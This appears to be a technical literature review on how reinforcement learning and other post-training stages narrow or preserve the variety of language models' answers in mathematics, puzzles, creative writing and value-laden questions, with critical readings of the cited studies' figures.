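ProRL lost the ability to solve about 7% of the problems its starting model could solve. Larger models lost less. A 14-billion-parameter version of Phi-4 lost 23 problems, under 1%, and gained 16. A model can miss a very hard problem through bad luck even in thousands of attempts, but luck should produce gains as well as losses, and every model tested lost more problems than it gained.

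In a more controlled comparison, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same problems using either supervised fine-tuning or DAPO, a variant of GRPO. On olympiad problems, supervised fine-tuning raised the model's pass@256 from 78.2% to 81.8%, while DAPO lowered it to 72.9%. Both methods improved on the starting model on the 2025 AIME, but that test has only 30 problems.

They also compared token entropy, which measures how uncertain a model is about its next word, with answer entropy, which measures how widely its final answers vary over 32 attempts. In ProRL, token entropy rose from 0.44 to 0.52 while answer entropy fell from 1.30 to 0.66. The two measures also moved in opposite directions in a 32-billion-parameter model trained with DAPO, but both fell in three other models.

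Wu and colleagues interpret the fall in answer entropy as a collapse onto fewer solutions, but their data do not establish this. Answer entropy includes wrong answers, and ProRL's average accuracy rose from 54.5% to 65.4%, so part of the fall may come from fewer mistakes. The result is better evidence that token entropy is a poor measure of variety in finished answers.

In *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2025) drew 256 answers per problem from models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and grouped the answers by how many short runs of characters they shared. Reinforcement learning sharply reduced the number of different wrong solutions and also reduced the number of different correct ones. Supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's reasoning added correct solutions without removing wrong ones.

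The number of groups of wrong solutions fell partly because a more accurate model produces fewer wrong answers to group. The drop for correct solutions is stronger evidence of lost diversity, because the trained models had more correct answers to group and still produced fewer groups. But grouping solutions by shared characters doesn't separate differences in method from differences in wording. Two accounts of the same algebra may fall into different groups if they use different phrases, so some of the loss may be what Yu and colleagues call standardization. The fine-tuned and reinforced models also learned from different data, so comparing them is less reliable than the comparison in Wu and colleagues' matched experiment.

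Matsutani and colleagues then split the answers into sentences and grouped the sentences by meaning. After reinforcement learning, the frequency of these groups fell about 2.5 times as steeply from the most common to the rarest, which means the models relied more heavily on a small number of standard steps.

The policy-gradient explanation covers why a rare correct answer becomes rarer on the problem being trained. In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) found that training on some problems can also harm performance on others. They trained models on about 40,000 mathematics problems and tracked the probability of correct solutions that the base model had written for problems outside the current batch. That probability fell during training, and pass@256 dropped below the base model's after about 300 steps. Larger falls in probability went with larger falls in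 pass@128, which suggests that the models lost some ability, although a correct solution can also become less probable merely because the model now words its solutions differently.

### A puzzle with a complete list of solutions

None of these studies could measure what share of all valid solutions a model finds, because nobody can list every way to solve an olympiad problem. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, avoided this difficulty by using Countdown, a puzzle in which the player adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides three or four numbers to reach a target, using each number exactly once. With 4, 5, 7 and 9 and a target of 24, solutions include 4 × 7 − 9 + 5 and 4 × 9 − 5 − 7.

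For each puzzle, a program lists every valid expression and merges those that differ only in the order or grouping of sums and products. A second program, which shares no code with the first, produced the same lists for 500 puzzles. Coverage is the share of a puzzle's list that a model finds in 320 attempts, averaged over the puzzles.

Zhou and Li also grouped the solutions by their opening, meaning the first number and the operation that follows it. Both solutions above open with "4 ×", while (9 − 5) × 7 − 4 opens with "9 −". The 150 test puzzles had about 2.5 workable openings each. For any opening b, the chance that the model solves the puzzle that way is

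P(solves through b) = P(starts with b) × P(finishes correctly, having started with b)

A solution can therefore disappear because the model stops starting it or because the model can no longer finish it.

The first experiment used PPO, an older algorithm related to GRPO, to train Qwen2.5-3B. PPO compares each attempt's reward with a learned estimate of the expected reward instead of a group average. The table shows six points in the run.

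| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.228 | 0.097 |
| 25 | 0.005 | 0.416 | 0.189 |
| 50 | 0.051 | 0.596 | 0.337 |
| 75 | 0.129 | 0.543 | 0.283 |
| 150 | 0.323 | 0.457 | 0.152 |
| 275 | 0.285 | 0.385 | 0.111 |

Coverage more than tripled in the first 50 steps. The base model rarely wrote answers in the required format, so early training produced solutions that the checker could now parse. Coverage then fell by two-thirds, from 0.337 to 0.111, while pass@1 rose from 0.051 to 0.285. Zhou and Li describe this rise as more than fiftyfold, but it is 5.6-fold by their own figures.

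The final model had lost most of the variety it had at step 50, but it had slightly higher coverage than the base model and solved more puzzles in 256 attempts. This run therefore does not reproduce the crossover that Yue and colleagues found. The last 125 steps also made the model worse on all three measures, including pass@1.

Average coverage would fall if the model stopped solving hard puzzles, so Zhou and Li looked separately at the 58 puzzles that it solved at both step 50 and step 275. Coverage on those fell from 0.564 to 0.286. This is strong evidence that training removed correct alternatives, because neither wrong answers nor puzzles the model stopped solving can affect the figure. Another 33 puzzles went from solved to unsolved and stayed unsolved even with 2,048 attempts each. In the main test, however, the final model produced no readable answer to any of them, so some of that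 loss may be a formatting failure.

The second experiment used public checkpoints from a GRPO run that started from the instruction-tuned version of the same model. Between steps 25 and 450, pass@1 rose from 0.121 to 0.429, while coverage fell from 0.467 to 0.268 and pass@256 fell from 0.750 to 0.621. The narrowing therefore does not depend on PPO or on one particular prompt.

### Supplying the first move

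To find out whether the models had stopped starting solutions or stopped finishing them, Zhou and Li measured the probability the models assigned to the solver's valid solutions at different stages of training. In the PPO run, tokens before the first operation became about 90 times less likely on average between steps 25 and 275, while later tokens became only about 1.3 times less likely. The GRPO run showed the same imbalance. Some of the change could come from how the models word their openings, so Zhou and Li needed a more direct test.

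In that test, the prompt restated the puzzle and ended with a first move, such as "Let me try: 4 *", and the model had to do the rest. The step-275 model completed a solution with the chosen opening in 1.8% of attempts without this help and 21.2% with it. Picking the remaining operations at random would succeed about 7% of the time. The step-50 model had reached only 11.3% with the same help, so the model had become better at finishing solutions that it now seldom started. The effect was smaller in the GRPO run, where the rate rose from 10.4% to 18.8% at the last checkpoint.

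Zhou and Li also identified 28 openings that the model used regularly at step 50 but never in 320 attempts at step 275. When they supplied one of these, the later model succeeded 52.9% of the time, about as often as the earlier one. With a wider set of 276 unused openings, it succeeded only 8.7% of the time. The model could still succeed with openings it had once used often, but many of the others may never have worked well for it.

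If the model still has the skill, changing its weights might bring the solutions back. Zhou and Li averaged the weights of layers 20 to 28 at step 275 with those from step 50. On 100 test puzzles, this raised coverage by 37%, from 0.111 to 0.152, without reducing accuracy. That is less than half the coverage at step 50, although the step-50 figure was measured with more attempts per puzzle. Taking half the attempts from each checkpoint raised coverage further, to 0.211, but cut pass@1 from 0.278 to 0.161. Asking the model for a different method had little effect.

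Ordinary mathematics problems have no complete list of solutions, so Zhou and Li compared the first calculation in each answer. Reinforcement learning raised the average pass@1 of Qwen2.5-7B on six benchmarks from 0.379 to 0.510 and left pass@64 almost unchanged. But the entropy of the first calculation fell by 30%. Among correct answers to GSM8K problems, this entropy fell from 0.894 to 0.285, so the disappearance of wrong answers can't explain the change.

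One of those problems asks how many cookies Henry baked last year, given that he has 110 left after several changes to this year's batch. The base model worked backwards from 110 in 10 of its 59 correct answers. The trained model nearly always set up an equation and never worked backwards in 64 attempts, so its answers would not show a pupil that second method even if they were all correct.

Accuracy does not require this much narrowing. Zhou and Li fine-tuned the model from the GRPO series on up to four solutions per puzzle. The result was far more varied than the last GRPO checkpoint (coverage of 0.709 versus 0.268) but less accurate (pass@1 of 0.333 versus 0.429). When they continued training the fine-tuned model with GRPO, its entropy fell to a low level. By contrast, reinforcement learning on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had first imitated a stronger one raised accuracy and barely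 changed the variety of first calculations, so the starting model seems to matter as well as the reward.

### Longer training and lucky guesses

ProRL, the main reply to Yue and colleagues, presented evidence that prolonged training can uncover behavior that the base model does not show even under extensive sampling, according to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026). A related argument is that losses appear mainly in fields where the starting model is already heavily trained, such as mathematics, and that other fields leave more to discover.

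NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes training a model on about 136,000 tasks in mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following. The researchers used a small KL penalty and periodically replaced its reference model with a more recent copy, so that the model could keep changing. Training took about 16,000 GPU-hours. Pass@1 improved by 14.7% on mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles. These gains do not contradict Yue and colleagues' findings, since their trained models also improved on pass@1.

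The counts in *The Invisible Leash?* are a better test, and they support part of the reply. ProRL gained 48 problems, 39 of them outside mathematics, but it lost 175, of which 113 were outside mathematics. Long training did reach new problems, but it lost more old ones. Four of ProRL's authors also co-wrote *The Invisible Leash?*, so the count does not come from a rival group. Wu and colleagues attribute the gains to new combinations of the starting model's existing skills and to better compliance with the required answer format.

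The two sides may be describing different conditions. In controlled experiments, *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found real gains at pass@128 only when earlier training had left room for improvement and the new tasks were difficult but within reach. If the base model already reaches 96% on a benchmark with 256 attempts, its score can fall much further than it can rise. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 GSM8K problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. However, longer training also modestly improved reasoning itself.

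Another objection is that pass@k usually checks only the final answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a 64% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 1,024 tries. Models don't guess evenly, but a base model with more varied wrong answers has more chances to be right by accident. Wen and colleagues, whose work Wu and colleagues summarize, therefore proposed counting an attempt only if its reasoning is also correct. RLVR looks better by that measure.

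To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest questions by hand. On GSM8K problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On hard AIME problems, the figures were five of six and four of six. The pattern was similar on the 18 AIME problems left after removing those that were easiest to guess. The crossover also appeared in code, which is harder to get right by luck because a program has to pass a set of tests. Guessing probably inflates base models' AIME scores when k is very large, but it is unlikely to explain the whole result.

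Pass@k also does not measure how many correct methods a model has. In Zhou and Li's test of the 7-billion-parameter model, pass@k hardly changed while first calculations became much less varied.

### Why these results set no ceiling

The conclusion that trained models remain bounded by their base models does not set a general limit on what AI can discover, because a stronger base model raises the bound. Developers can also add abilities before reinforcement learning begins, for instance by training on a stronger model's solutions. The frontier systems of 2026 have proved long-open conjectures, and nothing in these experiments conflicts with that.

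The experiments were also small. The models had between 1 and 32 billion parameters, and many runs lasted only a few hundred steps. In most runs, the model gave a single answer and received a score, with no chance to test an idea and revise it. Yue and colleagues leave open whether a model given much more training would eventually outperform its base model, and they suggest interaction with an environment as one way to achieve this.

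A base model may be able to produce outputs that are, in practice, too rare for anyone to find by sampling. If it would write a certain proof once in a billion attempts and training raises that to once in ten, the proof was technically within the base model's range, but the ability is new to any mathematician who uses the model. Such a success would not show that the model had kept its variety, because it could prove a new theorem while using fewer kinds of argument than before.

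### From solutions to prose

None of these tests asked a model for a story, a letter of condolence or career advice. The closest training tasks were in ProRL's instruction-following data, which included requests such as writing an essay on machine learning. The checker scored the essay on conditions such as having three paragraphs, not on its argument or style.

Zhou and Li's results suggest that models writing prose may lose variety mostly in how they begin. But only a few tokens follow the opening of a Countdown solution, whereas an essay can change direction in any paragraph. Even in longer Countdown problems, the trained model's advantage in finishing was smaller when more steps remained. In advice, the opening might matter because it frames the problem, or it might be a stock phrase that doesn't affect what follows.

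Nguyen and colleagues found that the effects of training spread from one mathematics problem to another. Those problems share notation, methods and a style of explanation, while a proof and a condolence letter have much less in common. A model might carry habits learned from mathematics over to writing letters, or it might use them only on problems that look like its training tasks.

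## Models trained on checkable tasks and tested on open-ended ones

Few researchers have trained a model on mathematics or code alone and then tested its stories and advice. The closest experiments suggest that rewarding correct mathematics does little harm to the quality of a model's writing, and may improve it when training starts from a base model. There is much less evidence about variety, because most tests score only one answer per prompt.

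### The ideal experiment

The ideal experiment would compare the starting model with a copy trained by reinforcement learning on checkable tasks alone. A second copy would learn by imitating worked solutions to the same problems, to test whether any training on mathematics has the same effect as training with a reward. Researchers would repeat each run several times, draw many answers to each open-ended prompt, and measure quality and variety separately, using both human readers and models as judges.

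The starting model affects what such an experiment can show. A base model barely follows instructions, so almost any further training raises its scores in conversation, and that gain can hide a loss. A finished chat model converses well from the start, so a loss is easier to see, but its earlier training may already have narrowed its range of responses.

Someone who finds recent models dull could be noticing any of three changes. The writing may have become worse. It may only seem worse because mathematics and code improved while it stayed the same. Or the answers may have become more alike, though each is as good as before.

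### Skills outside mathematics

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) meets the first half of this design, training on checkable tasks. The researchers trained three copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained one with GRPO, rewarding only correct answers. They trained the other two to imitate correct solutions from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, one with its long reasoning and one without. The table shows average scores on three groups of tests. The "non-reasoning" group covers answering questions about a passage, common sense about time, following checkable instructions and detecting false statements.

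| Tests | Base model | Imitation, long reasoning | Imitation, short answers | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 32.3 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 44.1 | 51.0 |
| Non-reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 29.0 | 53.2 |

(The middle row averages the individual scores. Two of the averages that the paper prints, including 60.0 for reinforcement learning, do not match them.)

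Reinforcement learning raised all four non-reasoning scores, while imitation lowered them all. With reinforcement learning, the score on CoQA, a test of answering questions about a passage, rose from 10.0 to 28.2, but the score for following instructions rose only from 69.2 to 70.0. Huan and colleagues summarize transfer by averaging relative gains, and CoQA accounts for 88% of the gain on the non-reasoning tests. A capable base model that scores 10% on simple reading questions is probably failing to answer in the expected format, so much of the improvement may be in formatting.

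They also checked which words the training had changed by looking at how highly the base model ranked each token that a trained model wrote. In a resignation email, the reinforcement-learning model used 14 tokens whose rank had shifted. The imitation model used 158, including "Hmm" and "Wait", which come from mathematical reasoning and don't belong in a resignation email. This is good evidence that imitation can carry habits from mathematics into other writing, and that reinforcement learning did so much less. It is weak evidence about variety, because a model that always chose the base model's top-ranked token would show no shift in rank but would write the same email every time.

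Reinforcement learning may disturb a model's other skills less than imitation does, because the model learns from its own answers. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. Some learned by imitation, and others by GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty. As the GRPO models improved at the new task, their scores on six tests of knowledge, common sense, instruction-following and code barely changed. The imitation models' scores fell, most sharply after training on mathematics.

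The best predictor of this forgetting was the KL divergence between the starting model and the trained one, measured on the new task. It accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models. It accounted for 96% in a toy experiment, where the researchers trained a small network to tell even digits from odd ones and checked whether it could still recognize clothes.

To find the cause, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four training methods on the chemistry questions. The methods that used the model's own fresh answers preserved earlier skills better, whether or not they also penalized wrong answers, so the source of the answers made the difference. In the toy version, imitation could even beat reinforcement learning when its labels came from the perfect-scoring distribution closest to the starting model.

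They also prove that, under idealized conditions, policy-gradient training reaches the perfect-scoring model with the lowest KL divergence from its starting point. In the earlier example with two correct answers, that model would give A 75% of the time and B 25%, keeping the original three-to-one ratio. But the proof assumes that each round of training is a complete projection onto the nearest suitable distribution. With small ordinary updates, the ratio in the same example reached 24 to one.

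A small KL divergence also doesn't guarantee that variety survives. Once the model in the example is 99% correct, its divergence from the starting model is 3.0 bits if the ratio is still three to one, and 3.2 bits if the ratio has grown to 24 to one. Nearly all of the divergence comes from removing the wrong answer, so the near-disappearance of B adds little. A model can therefore stay close to its starting point by this measure, and keep its old skills, while its answers become much less varied.

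Reinforcement learning can cause less forgetting than fine-tuning and still cause some. *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (2025) reports that training Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that handles images as well as text, only on reasoning rewards lowered its performance on perception by 7%. Yet *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) cites a separate study of such models that found, as Shenfeld and colleagues did, that reinforcement learning erased less prior knowledge than fine-tuning.

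Formatting habits learned in training can also carry over to unrelated tasks. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), reinforcement learning on code alone appeared to make a base model's output so rigid that the test software had trouble extracting its answers to other kinds of question. This finding concerns layout rather than prose.

### Conversation and creative writing

None of those tests involved writing a story or giving advice. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025) tested conversation and creative writing, and concludes that reasoning learned through RLVR does not carry over well to tasks such as outlining an essay or planning meals. The most relevant model it tested is SimpleRL-Zoo, which another team made by training Qwen2.5-7B with rewards for correct mathematics. The table compares it with three other versions of Qwen2.5-7B. WildBench and AlpacaEval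 2 test answers to a wide range of user requests. Judging models assign all the scores, which run from −100 to 100 on WildBench and from 0 to 100 on the other tests.

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | WildBench | AlpacaEval 2 | Creative Writing v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | −65.8 | 4.5 | 39.1 |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 4.9 | 35.4 | 53.2 |
| Reinforcement learning on chat requests | 22.2 | 54.0 | 54.0 |
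| Developer's own chat version | 22.2 | 37.1 | 49.8 |

Compared with its base model, which is the fair comparison for judging the effect of training on mathematics, SimpleRL-Zoo's mathematics model gained 71 points on WildBench and 14 on creative writing. It scored above the developer's chat version on creative writing but 17 points below it on WildBench. That gap can't show that training on mathematics made the model worse, because the mathematics model didn't receive the chat training that the other version did.

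Any training that teaches a base model to answer and then stop should raise its score, so training on mathematics probably did not teach the model to tell better stories. Bhaskar and colleagues trained the model in the third row on real users' requests, with a reward model that predicts human preferences, and had it reason before answering. It scored less than a point higher on creative writing than the mathematics model, which supports this explanation for the fiction scores. The choice of reward made a much larger difference in general conversation. Different teams trained the two models with different settings, so only large gaps between their scores are meaningful.

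The paper's broader comparison includes three other models trained on mathematics, which scored between 40.1 and 68.4 on creative writing. Those models learned by imitating stronger ones, so their results are a poor guide to the reward's effect.

In *Omni-Thinker*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) come closest to the ideal design. They used GRPO to train separate copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model that could already write, on mathematics, code, factual questions or creative writing. The mathematics set had 12,000 problems, and the code set was about as large. A judging model compared creative writing and role-play from the starting model and each copy with GPT-4's. The starting model and the copy trained on mathematics each won 74.2% of the comparisons, and the copy trained on code won 71.6%.

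Mathematics training left writing quality unchanged, while the model's average mathematics score rose slightly, from 55.5 to 56.9. The small drop after code training may be noise, since the test, MT-Bench, has only ten questions in each of the two categories, and the paper reports standard deviations of about 2 points for similar writing scores. The runs also probably changed the model only a little, because GRPO included a KL penalty and the mathematics score rose by just 1.4 points. A longer run without the penalty might affect writing more.

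The copy trained on factual questions did much worse, at 63.0%, even though a program could check its answers by matching text. So knowing that a reward is checkable is not enough to predict how it will affect writing. Training on short factual answers may have made the model's writing brief or flat, but the experiment did not isolate the reason.

Another result complicates the explanation in *RL's Razor*. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on correct answers it had written itself, across all the tasks, and its writing score fell to 44.2%, so training on its own answers evidently did not prevent this drop. One difference is that the model wrote those answers once, before training began, while the methods that Shenfeld and colleagues favour sample new answers from the model as it changes.

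### Rules about the writing itself

Some checkable rewards apply directly to prose, such as rewards for keeping to a word limit, including a required phrase, or writing a set number of paragraphs. These seem to conflict with good writing more than rewards for correct mathematics do.

Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, trained one copy of Qwen3-30B-A3B on creative and empathetic tasks and another on following instructions. The creative copy lost 6.0 points on Collie and 5.9 on IFEval, two tests of following constraints. The instruction copy lost 2.2 points on EQ-Bench3, a test of emotional intelligence. Huang and colleagues call this trade-off the "seesaw effect" and describe the second result as a loss of creativity. But EQ-Bench3 measures creativity only indirectly and the drop is small, so the evidence that instruction training reduces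 creativity is weaker than the evidence that creative training makes a model worse at following constraints.

Training on instructions first and creative tasks afterwards eased the conflict. The final model gained 4.1 points on Creative Writing v3 and 4.5 on Collie, and lost only 1.9 on IFEval. It also lost 4.3 points on a coding test, so training on open-ended tasks can reduce performance on checkable ones. Huang and colleagues did not combine their rubrics with rewards for mathematics or code, and they leave open whether the same conflict would appear there. In *RLMR*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues similarly report that methods with a single reward failed to improve literary quality and obedience to constraints at the same time.

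*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes the problem in a general-purpose model that NVIDIA trained in stages. Preference training raised scores on ArenaHard, a chat test, by 18 to 20 points but lowered scores on IFEval, a test of obeying checkable instructions, by 12 to 21. The next stage rewarded the model for obeying such instructions. In early trials, a reward based only on the rules lowered the chat scores, because a badly written summary still earned full marks if it stayed under 300 words. Ettinger and colleagues saw the same pattern in Olmo 3. NVIDIA reduced the damage in its reasoning models by adding a preference score to the reward whenever an answer satisfied the rules. The instruction stage also generally lowered the model's entropy. It reduced scores on ArenaHard and some other tests, and later training on mathematics and code restored most of the others but not the ArenaHard score.

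The developers argue that one stage overwrites another mainly when the two stages have conflicting rewards and similar prompts. That would explain why word limits interfere with writing more than algebra does, because a request for a short summary resembles other writing requests and an algebra problem does not. The successor paper, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), repeats the claim that training in one domain rarely lowers benchmark scores in domains trained earlier. Both papers describe complete training programmes rather than controlled comparisons of writing, so the explanation is plausible but untested for style.

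Most of these scores come from judging models, which can miss faults that a reader would notice. One of Huang and colleagues' rubrics rewards plain, restrained prose and penalizes cliché, yet an answer they present to show the rubric's benefits contains the line "My body was a symphony of ache". A creative writing score can therefore stay flat or rise even if many readers would find the style artificial.

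### Variety before and after training

Li and colleagues also measured the model's entropy. Reinforcement learning on mathematics or code lowered it on every type of task, including creative writing. Training on creative writing, with a judging model's preferences as the reward, raised it. The change depended mostly on the training task, and less on the task in the prompt.

This result and the unchanged writing score could mean that the stories become more alike while each stays as good. They do not establish this, because token entropy can fall without finished answers becoming less varied, and Li and colleagues did not compare several complete stories written for the same prompt.

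Li and colleagues suggest that training makes the model behave as if it were sampled at a lower temperature. If training sharpens the probabilities in the final layer, the change will affect every task, because all tasks use that layer. Users could then recover some of the lost variety by raising the temperature. In mathematics, however, Yue and colleagues closed only part of the gap that way. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the temperature change directly.

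In a test of how temperature during training affects quality, a copy of the model trained on creative writing at a temperature of 0.1 won 82.5% of comparisons, against 78.3% for a copy trained at 1.0. If low-entropy writing can score higher with a judging model, quality scores are a poor way to detect lost variety and might even rise as variety falls.

Experiments from 2026 have done little to settle this question. *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (2026) describes RLVR as a still unexplored way to improve creativity. Several newer papers measure variety in open-ended answers, but they train models on open-ended tasks rather than checkable ones. In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026), a program scores answers to open-ended prompts by comparing their content and style with good reference answers. The researchers drew five answers per prompt and calculated Self-BLEU, which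 measures how many runs of words the answers share, with higher scores meaning more repetition. The score was 23.7 for the original chat model and 24.0 after training. Checkable rewards therefore need not make open-ended answers much more alike in wording, at least when the rewards score the writing itself.

*RISE-RL* (2026) compares sets of six answers to the same creative prompt. Ordinary rubric training lowered Qwen3-4B's coherence and style scores, while the paper's proposed method improved every quality score and raised diversity by 5.8%. *CreativeInstruct* (2026) starts with a model tuned for more diverse writing and trains it on mathematics. That model did 4% better on a set of competition problems than an ordinary chat model given the same training. This suggests that variety in writing may help a model learn mathematics, but it doesn't show how learning mathematics affects that variety.

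Karouzos and colleagues provide part of the missing measurement. Their comparison of Olmo 3 models includes stories generated by versions trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model.

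## Where diversity is lost across the stages of post-training

Karouzos and colleagues tested Olmo 3 after every stage of post-training and found that supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning removed most of the variety in its answers. The last stage, reinforcement learning, changed that variety little on average.

Post-training makes answers more alike. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) reported in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* that RLHF reduces variety both among answers to one prompt and across answers to different prompts. Their reward came from a model of human preferences, so the result is limited evidence about rewards for correct answers. Later studies traced the loss of variety to different stages: DPO for stories, the reward step for creative writing, and supervised fine-tuning for reasoning. According to Karouzos and colleagues,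 none of these studies separated the effect of a training method from the effect of the data used with it.

### Three routes from one base model

Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 versions of Olmo 3 with 7 billion parameters: the base model, six RL-Zero models, and three successive versions each of Think and Instruct. Unlike Think, Instruct answers without first writing out its reasoning. The 15 tasks included summaries, mathematics, code, short stories and questions about values. Most tasks had about 500 prompts, and each model answered every prompt 16 times. The researchers analyzed only the final answers from the Think models, so the results don't show whether a model considered several approaches before settling on one.

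The table shows how much semantic diversity each stage removed or restored, in percentage points of the base model's diversity, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Models | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

On the Vendi scale, the base model gave about 3.4 effectively different answers out of 16, and the finished Think and Instruct models gave about 1.8. The sampling temperature of 0.6 explains little of this difference. At its recommended settings, the base model would have given somewhat more varied answers.

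Instruct's SFT figure combines two rounds of fine-tuning. Ettinger and colleagues started Instruct from the Think model after that model's own fine-tuning, because this raised benchmark scores. The model lost 62 points in the first round and regained 24 in the second, so fine-tuning can evidently restore variety as well as remove it.

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the data. Two models wrote most of Think's example answers, while Instruct's came from a wider range of sources. They advise developers who value diversity not to rely on only one or two teacher models. Their explanation is plausible, but no experiment varied the number of teachers alone, and Instruct's data also left out written reasoning and added examples of using software tools. Karouzos and colleagues list GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 among Instruct's sources, but Ettinger and colleagues say they replaced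 answers from older models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones from GPT-4.1.

Some of the variety that Instruct regained was also of little use. On news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, its second round of fine-tuning raised the diversity of its summaries from 0.083 to 0.223. But a judging model rated those summaries better than the reference summaries only 20% of the time, compared with 97% for the Think model that Instruct started from. DPO then cut diversity to 0.075 and raised the win rate to 95%. On this task, much of the diversity that DPO removed may have come from bad summaries.

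DPO did much less to Think, probably because Think had little variety left to lose. Karouzos and colleagues also suggest that a narrowed model gets smaller updates from DPO, because the preferred and rejected answers are both close to what it would write anyway. The formula gives little support for this. DPO minimizes −log σ(m), where σ is the logistic function and m measures how far training has shifted the model towards the preferred answer y₁ and away from the rejected answer y₂:

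m = β × [log(π(y₁)/π₀(y₁)) − log(π(y₂)/π₀(y₂))]

Each pair's update has weight σ(−m). When the stage begins, π equals π₀, so m is zero and every pair has weight one half, however narrow the model is. Olmo also didn't write the answers being compared. Many came from two Qwen models of very different sizes, so there is no particular reason for both answers in a pair to resemble what Olmo would write.

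### What the reinforcement learning stage changed

Reinforcement learning had little effect on diversity on average, but it caused one large loss, on GSM8K, the set of school word problems. Instruct's score there fell from 0.141 to 0.078, a drop equal to 37% of the base model's diversity. Accuracy rose only from 77% to 80%, so the removal of mistakes can't explain the drop. Among correct answers alone, diversity fell just as sharply, from 0.137 to 0.074. Other researchers found a similar narrowing when they trained models on mathematics. The stage had less effect on harder problems, where Instruct's diversity fell 9 points on algebra and rose 2 on geometry.

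It also made wording more uniform on nearly every task, in both Think and Instruct. Lexical diversity fell from 0.47 to 0.36 for Instruct's answers to GSM8K, but only from 0.83 to 0.80 for Think's stories. The base model's much lower score for stories may reflect repetition, since the measure counts phrases repeated within an answer as well as between answers.

In Think, semantic diversity rose even as wording became more uniform. The largest gain was 11 points, on the CNN and Daily Mail summaries. Think and Instruct went through the same reinforcement learning stage, so Karouzos and colleagues argue that Think gained variety and Instruct lost it because they had different starting points.

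But the Think and Instruct stages differed. For Think, Ettinger and colleagues removed prompts that the model already handled well in more than 62.5% of attempts. For Instruct, they skipped this filter, chose easier mathematics and code, and set a much lower limit on answer length. The easier training set might itself explain the loss of diversity on GSM8K, because training on problems a model can already solve mostly reinforces the method it already uses.

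This stage also mixed checkable rewards with scores from a judging model. The judging model scored general chat, which made up 29% of the prompts for Instruct and about a fifth for Think. The small changes at this stage therefore reflect both kinds of reward, which could have had opposite effects.

Karouzos and colleagues also suggest that reinforcement learning without a KL penalty can partly undo the narrowing caused by DPO. Instruct had no KL penalty either, yet it narrowed further. The study has no matching run with the penalty, so it can't isolate the penalty's effect.

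### Stories and contested topics

Stories and questions about values matter most for the complaint that models have become uniform. The story prompts came from WritingPrompts, and the questions about values came from PRISM, a dataset built to study what people from different backgrounds want from chatbots. Karouzos and colleagues found essentially no overlap between either set and the post-training data they checked. The table uses the same units as before.

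| Task and model | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, Think | −56 | −6 | −1 | 37% |
| Stories, Instruct | −49 | −9 | −4 | 37% |
| PRISM, Think | −75 | −3 | +1 | 22% |
| PRISM, Instruct | −65 | −11 | −1 | 22% |

In all four rows, reinforcement learning changed diversity by no more than 4 points. Most of the loss in diversity happened before that stage.

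The base model's 16 stories amounted to 6.9 effectively different ones, while the finished models' stories amounted to 2.6. Yet GPT-4.1-mini judged the finished models' stories better than the base model's more than 97% of the time. Think's win rate was already 96.8% after fine-tuning, so reinforcement learning contributed little to this improvement either.

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the models write better stories but vary them in a formulaic way. The win rates need some caution, because a base model often doesn't do what the prompt asks and so is a weak opponent. The judge also compared stories two at a time, so it couldn't penalize a model for telling much the same story 16 times.

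On PRISM, the effective number of answers fell from 4.6 to 1.6 for both finished models. Think's large losses were not limited to value-laden tasks, although Karouzos and colleagues describe its losses as steepest there. Think lost slightly more on one set of news summaries (80%) than on PRISM (78%), and it lost only 48% on WildBench, which the paper classes with PRISM as a test of contested topics.

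Their logical measure concerns whether the answers took different positions. Its classifier scores a pair of answers 1 if they are neutral, lower if one tends to imply the other, and higher if they tend to contradict each other. The base model scored 1.09, Think 1.04 and Instruct 0.95. Karouzos and colleagues interpret this as a sign that Instruct's answers had converged in stance as well as in form, but the difference of 0.09 between Think and Instruct is weak evidence for that. The classifier compares the first sentences of two answers, then the second sentences, and so on. Answers to PRISM averaged more than 700 words, so many of the paired sentences were probably about different things.

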